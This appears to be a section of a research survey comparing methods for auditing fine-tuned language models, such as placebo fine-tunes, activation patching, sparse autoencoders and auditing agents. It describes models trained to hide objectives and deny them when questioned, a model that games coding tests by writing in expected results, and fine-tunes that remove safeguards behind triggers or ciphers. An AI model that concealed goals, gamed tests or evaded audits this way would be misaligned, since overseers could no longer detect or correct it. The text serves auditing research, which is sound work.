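In most of the studies described so far, researchers chose their own models and used one kind of access, so a method may have revealed more because the change was easier to find. A fairer comparison keeps the model the same and varies what the investigator can see. Ciaperoni and colleagues come close by applying nearly every type of method to one small model. Other researchers hide a behaviour in a model and give teams or automated agents different tools to find it.

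### One medical fine-tune, several methods

Ciaperoni and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on bad medical advice. As a placebo, they fine-tuned the same model on correct medical advice with the same settings. They defined B as the percentage of 93 urgent prompts for which the answer recommended immediate help, and measured it by searching the answers for set phrases. They set the threshold ε at 10 percentage points.

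| Version | Recommends urgent care | Change from the reference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 29.0% | | |
| Updated | 10.8% | −18.3 points | −29.0 to −8.6 |
| Placebo | 36.6% | +7.5 points | −4.3 to 18.3 |

Anyone who can query all three models can produce this table. It supports the claims that the behaviour changed and that bad advice caused the change, because the updated version and the placebo differed only in the quality of the advice. Repeating the fine-tuning with other random seeds gave rates between 8.6% and 10.8%. However, the researchers could make the placebo and choose a suitable B only because they knew what the training data contained. Without that knowledge, an outsider might never have asked about urgent symptoms, much as the methods that use only outputs failed to detect the model that assumed its user was a woman.

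The other methods add detail about how the change works, and nearly all of them need the weights. Integrated gradients estimates how much each word of a prompt contributes to the answer by gradually changing a blank input into the prompt and adding up the gradients along the way. In an example prompt, "headache" contributed most to the updated version's answer. After the reference version's scores were subtracted, "mild" showed the largest increase, and this held for three fine-tuning runs. This suggests that the updated version plays down symptoms that users describe as mild. But the evidence comes from one prompt, and someone with only black-box access could test the idea more directly by removing "mild" from many prompts and comparing both versions' answers.

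CKA showed the largest difference between the versions at layer 22 of 24. Paraphrased prompts and new fine-tuning runs gave almost the same pattern across layers, with correlations of 0.99. Ciaperoni and colleagues then copied activations between versions at each step of generation:

| Model that writes the answer | Activations copied in | Urgent care before | Urgent care after |
|---|---|---|---|
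| Updated | Reference, layer 22 | 10.8% | 22.6% |
| Updated | Reference, layer 3 | 10.8% | 7.5% |
| Reference | Updated, layer 22 | 29.0% | 10.8% |
| Placebo | Reference, layer 22 | 36.6% | 28.0% |

At layer 22 the necessity score is therefore about 0.65, meaning that the patch undid about two thirds of the change, and the sufficiency score is 1. The patch looked more effective when a judge model rated the safety of the answers from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 1.97 to 3.73 with the patch, slightly above the reference version's 3.57, so by this measure the patch undid the whole change.

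To steer the model, they trained a linear probe that told the two versions' answers apart with over 90% accuracy, then subtracted the probe's direction from the activations. The advice in their example became safer. They give no urgent-care rate for the steered model and no measure of side effects, so it is unclear how useful steering would be.

A sparse autoencoder then showed that features for confusion and mood symptoms, acute injuries and chest pain on exertion had weakened, while one for diet and long-term risk had strengthened. These changes are consistent with a model that tells people to wait. However, a feature for poisoning, overdose and traumatic injury had also strengthened, which doesn't fit that explanation well. Each feature's label was based on ten prompts, and nobody tested whether these features affect the advice.

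Finally, the researchers searched the training data for examples similar to a response in which the model told a user to relax and see whether the symptoms lasted. The closest match described chest pressure spreading to the jaw and recommended waiting a few more days. Comparing gradients gave a similar top example, which blamed possible signs of a heart attack on anxiety or muscle strain. Most of the other top ten examples also advised delay. These examples are plausible causes of the response, but the whole dataset consists of bad medical advice, so a search was likely to find examples like these anyway. Retraining the model without them would have been a better test of whether they caused the response.

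### Is the effect of the patch specific?

Ciaperoni and colleagues conclude that layer 22 is causally involved in the shift and that the patch works specifically on that shift. They support the second conclusion by noting that the patch did not raise the placebo's rate. But the placebo started above the reference version, so a patch that moves any model towards the reference version would lower the placebo's rate. That rate did fall, from 34 of 93 prompts to 26, compared with 27 for the reference version. The fall may be due to chance, since its interval runs from −20.4 to 2.2 points, but it fits a general effect at least as well as a specific one.

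This pull is expected at layer 22, the third from last, because only two of the model's own layers run after the patch. The comparison with layer 3 doesn't rule out this explanation, because 21 updated layers run after that patch and can still produce the new behaviour. Patches at several middle layers would have been more informative. The reverse patch supports the narrower conclusion that the last two layers did not need to change, because the updated version's activations at layer 22 are enough to produce the full drop in the reference version.

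In all three larger models, ordinary CKA selected the last layer, where patching is uninformative, so the researchers switched to whitened CKA to choose a layer.

| Model | Lowest whitened CKA | Layer patched | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 13 of 32 | Layer 13 | Lowest score |
| Qwen3 4B | Layer 15 of 36 | Layer 13 | Patching layer 15 broke several answers |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Last layer | Third from last | Avoids the last layer and matches the small model |

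The patch made the answers safer and more like the reference version's in all three models. However, the researchers used the rule to choose the layer in only one of them, and for Qwen3 4B they changed the layer after seeing what the patch did. These experiments can't show that CKA finds the layers that matter, because there are no results for layers where CKA was high.

### The black-box version of the experiment

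Ciaperoni and colleagues also ran a version that uses only the models' text, with Llama 3.1 8B. This time the placebo had learned creative writing. They asked each model about the 93 urgent cases twice, once as before and once with "but it's probably something serious" added.

| Version | Urgent care without the clause | Effect of the clause | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 46.2% | About +10 points | 2.2 to 17.2 |
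| Updated | 2.2% | About +1 point | −4.3 to 5.4 |
| Placebo | 48.4% | About +4 points | −4.3 to 12.9 |

The clause had a significant effect only on the reference version. Ciaperoni and colleagues infer that the updated version had become less sensitive to such wording, but that this loss was not specific to the medical training, because the placebo showed it too. By their account, the placebo prevented them from wrongly attributing the loss to the medical training.

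The data do not show that the placebo lost any sensitivity. The same underlying effect can easily produce a significant result in one model and a non-significant result in another, and these two intervals overlap for most of their length. The difference between the reference version and the placebo is about 5 points, plus or minus roughly 11. To claim a loss, the researchers would have needed to test that difference directly, with several times as many prompts.

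It isn't clear that the updated version lost sensitivity. If the clause multiplies the odds of urgent advice by 1.5 in every model, a rate of 46.2% would rise by about 10 points and a rate of 2.2% by about 1 point, which matches the observed changes. The updated version made too few urgent recommendations for the experiment to distinguish this constant effect from a real loss of sensitivity. The most reliable result, shown in the second column, is that the rate fell by 44 points after training on bad advice and hardly changed after training on creative writing.

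### The transition report

Ciaperoni and colleagues propose that developers record such findings in a transition report, and they fill one in for the small Qwen model. The report identifies both versions, the intervention and the measured shift. It also covers location, changed features, training examples, causal tests, a possible repair and where to find the prompts and code. It marks the CKA and attribution results as correlational and the patching result as causal. A release committee could use the report to hold back an update, and an incident team could consult it after complaints.

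The researchers do not know when the shift began or whether layer 22 changed gradually or suddenly, because they did not examine intermediate checkpoints. The report lists this as its one open item. It also warns that the feature labels are approximate and that the safety scores depend on the judge. It ends with a list of provisions in the EU AI Act, Californian law and Chinese regulations to which the evidence is relevant, but states that the evidence does not establish compliance.

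Separating the types of evidence helps readers see that the chain from fine-tuning to layer 22 to weaker symptom features to worse advice includes a link that is only correlational. But the format does not prevent overconfidence. The report describes the patch's effect as specific, although the same entry shows the placebo falling towards the reference version, which casts doubt on that claim. The report would be more reliable if it gave, for each causal claim, the strongest remaining alternative explanation and the experiment that could rule it out.

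### A blind audit

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues set up a game in which the investigators, unlike the medical researchers, did not know what they were looking for. One group trained a model to exploit supposed biases of reward models and to conceal this, and four other teams tried to find out what was wrong with it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four succeeded. Summarising the study in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger write that sparse autoencoders could recover the hidden objective, while direct questions never did under realistic conditions.

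Four teams are too few to show which tools matter, since teams also differ in skill, and nobody can replay the game after learning the answer. Automated agents can repeat it as often as needed. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel with the same access and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

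Anthropic says interpretability and searching the training data by meaning were key to winning the game. In one run, interpretability results suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so its success rates may be lower on new cases.

The training data was so valuable partly because of how the model learned its objective. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open copy of the model whose training included synthetic documents as well as demonstrations. An investigator who finds such documents can read about the biases directly. Someone who sees only the model's answers may notice chocolate in an odd recipe, but the recipe doesn't show that the model expects a reward for including it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) goes further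 and states that outside reviewers cannot detect these biases from outputs alone, because the biases are fictional.

Better interpretability tools may reduce investigators' need for a model's training data. In a study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences did better than agents without it, and they could succeed without the model's training data.

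Finding symptoms is still easier than finding the objective behind them. Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter, similar to the one for reporting changes in safety, to make fine-tuned models describe their own behaviour. With the adapter, the copied model's descriptions included 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without it. The descriptions never mentioned the objective connecting the biases, which was to get high scores from reward models.

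### AuditBench

The 56 models in AuditBench allow a broader comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues made each one by training Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or defending the dignity of objects. Some models learned the behaviour from demonstrations and others from synthetic documents about it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess to its behaviour. Some models only learned to imitate answers that revealed nothing, while others were trained with a stricter method, KTO, which also penalised confessions.

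The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. These are averages over 16 runs per model:

| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with automatic prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatic prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
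| Prefilling with automatic prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without automatic prompts | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, and prefilling forces its answer to begin with chosen words. With automatic prompts, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and returns all the results at once. The automatic prompts were decisive because agents rarely used the tools well on their own. In two thirds of the runs with plain text completion, they never tried it.

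The best white-box tools were steering with a direction that encouraged confessions and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little. For models trained on synthetic documents with the milder training against confession, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on demonstrations, the rate stayed at about 34%. After KTO, the agent's success rate was 3 to 4 points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

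Some individual cases show why deeper access can fail to help:

- One model was sceptical of AI regulation. Chat alone revealed this in 1 of 16 runs, sparse autoencoder features in 8 and activation oracles in 14. But two of the black-box tools with automatic prompts succeeded in 15.
- Another model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it and treated other users normally. No white-box tool helped. When the agent had the model write users' messages, it invented users from Anthropic, which gave away the trigger.
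- A third model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output of programming contests, but the agent went on asking generic questions about puzzles.
- Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these.

The black-box tools in this comparison need more than a normal chat service. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) also classes writing part of the user's turn as black-box because it involves only tokens, but calls it non-standard access. With an ordinary chat window, a customer's results would be closer to the 35.5% than to the 58.0%. A provider could grant these extra options without releasing any weights.

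Text completion also works unusually well on some of these models. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may write more such documents when it continues raw text. Text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group. On models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

Shenoy and colleagues later tested their adapter, which requires the weights, on AuditBench. It reached 59%, compared with the 53% they give for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. But text completion is only one point behind in Sheshadri and colleagues' figures. The adapter also requires hundreds of other fine-tuned models with known behaviours.

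### Adding the reference version and the training data

AuditBench's agent sees only the updated version, so it may report an odd habit that Llama 3.3 70B already had before the update, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave their agent both versions of the model and the fine-tuning data, but no tool for accessing the weights. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, had to detect customers who use a provider's fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards. It gave risk scores to eight harmful and five benign fine-tunes, 20 times each.

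| What the agent could use | Detected, 1% false alarms | Detected, 5% false alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both versions | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Training data, questions and a test adapted to the data | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
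| All of these, summaries of the data and a code tool | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Questioning both versions was almost useless on its own, because several of the harmful models behaved well unless a request contained a trigger or used a secret code. The agent could work out what to ask from the training data. In one case, it learned a cipher from three training examples, used it to write a harmful request and decoded the answer. The reference version could not interpret the same message.

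The ranking of the best combinations is less certain. There were only 100 audits of benign models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means a single false alarm, and one unusual score can change the result a lot. Without the code tool, the full set had a detection rate of 4.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate and 59.5% at 5%. By AUC, the training data alone did better than the full set. With more tools, audits also found real but unintended weaknesses in benign fine-tunes, which counted as false alarms. Pooling also helped here. With training data and questions, combining ten audits raised the detection rate at zero false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%.

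Lamerton and Roger found a similar advantage in having access to the training data. Black-box audits mostly missed a narrow hidden behaviour that a model could detect by reading the data. But some data reveals little to a reader. The attack that Egler and colleagues' agent detected least often used only lists of numbers from a misaligned model. Access to the weights can help in such cases. Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to nine models trained to answer harmful requests in cipher. For seven of the models, at least one of five runs identified the loss of refusals. The adapter's outputs never mentioned the ciphers.

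### When outputs already contain the answer

A white-box tool may appear to help only because the black-box investigator asked poor questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to prevent this in *Pando*. They trained 720 small Gemma models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to explain it falsely, and some learned no explanation. An agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with a tool's output, and predicted new ones.

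Their reasoning also gives a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the ten decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output and Y the decision on a new case X. The best possible accuracy with the tool exceeds the best without it by at most

√(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that W gives about Y beyond what D, V and X already give. If that is zero, the tool cannot help. If it is 0.02 (in units called nats), the tool can add at most 10 percentage points.

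When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they didn't, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points, while the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients reflected which information determined the decision. The other tools mostly reflected what the information was, whether or not the model used it.

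Those rules were artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses behaviour that nobody implanted and asks an agent to predict how changes to the situation would affect it. In Anthropic's account of the experiment, agents could also take up to five readings of the model's activations with one of three tools, all of which had helped in earlier games with fine-tuned models. No agent with a tool did better than one that saw only the transcript. One of the tools describes activations in sentences, an approach that had helped agents investigate the deliberately misaligned model. Barez and colleagues also report that activation oracles have not given investigating agents clear gains.

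### Why the results differ

These results seem to conflict with those of Minder and colleagues, whose agent did much better with activation differences than with text alone. One likely reason is that their agent had evidence from both model versions, while AuditBench's white-box tools examined only one.

| Study | Versions available to the investigator | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Ciaperoni and colleagues | Both, and a placebo | Placebo for the cause, patching for the location |
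| Anthropic, hidden objective | Updated only | Interpretability and training data |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Updated only | Black-box tools with automatic prompts |
| Egler and colleagues | Both | Training data with adapted tests |
| Zhong and colleagues | Updated only | Truthful explanations, otherwise gradients |

A sparse autoencoder applied to one version shows everything the model is representing, most of which the update did not change. Subtracting the reference version removes much of this unchanged content. The adapter from Shenoy and colleagues is an intermediate case because it examines one version but is trained on many fine-tunes of the same original model. It reported two behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when fine-tuning had added them, but in only 8% and 10% when the original model already had them. It is therefore more sensitive to changes than to existing behaviour,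 though some of its reports may describe behaviour the original model already had.

The choice of model organisms also affects the comparison. Narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear internal traces, which favours white-box tools and makes their weak results on AuditBench more discouraging. These clear traces may also explain why the tools helped less with natural behaviour. AuditBench's models learned to hide what they do, but most commercial updates do not involve such training, so simple questions may reveal more about an ordinary update than they did in these games.

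None of these studies varies the depth of access and the number of versions separately. AuditBench would make this fairly easy, because its original model, Llama 3.3 70B, is public. Researchers could run the same agent with and without the original model as a reference, and with and without white-box tools in each case. That would show how much of the advantage Minder and colleagues found comes from seeing the activations and how much from having another version to compare them with.
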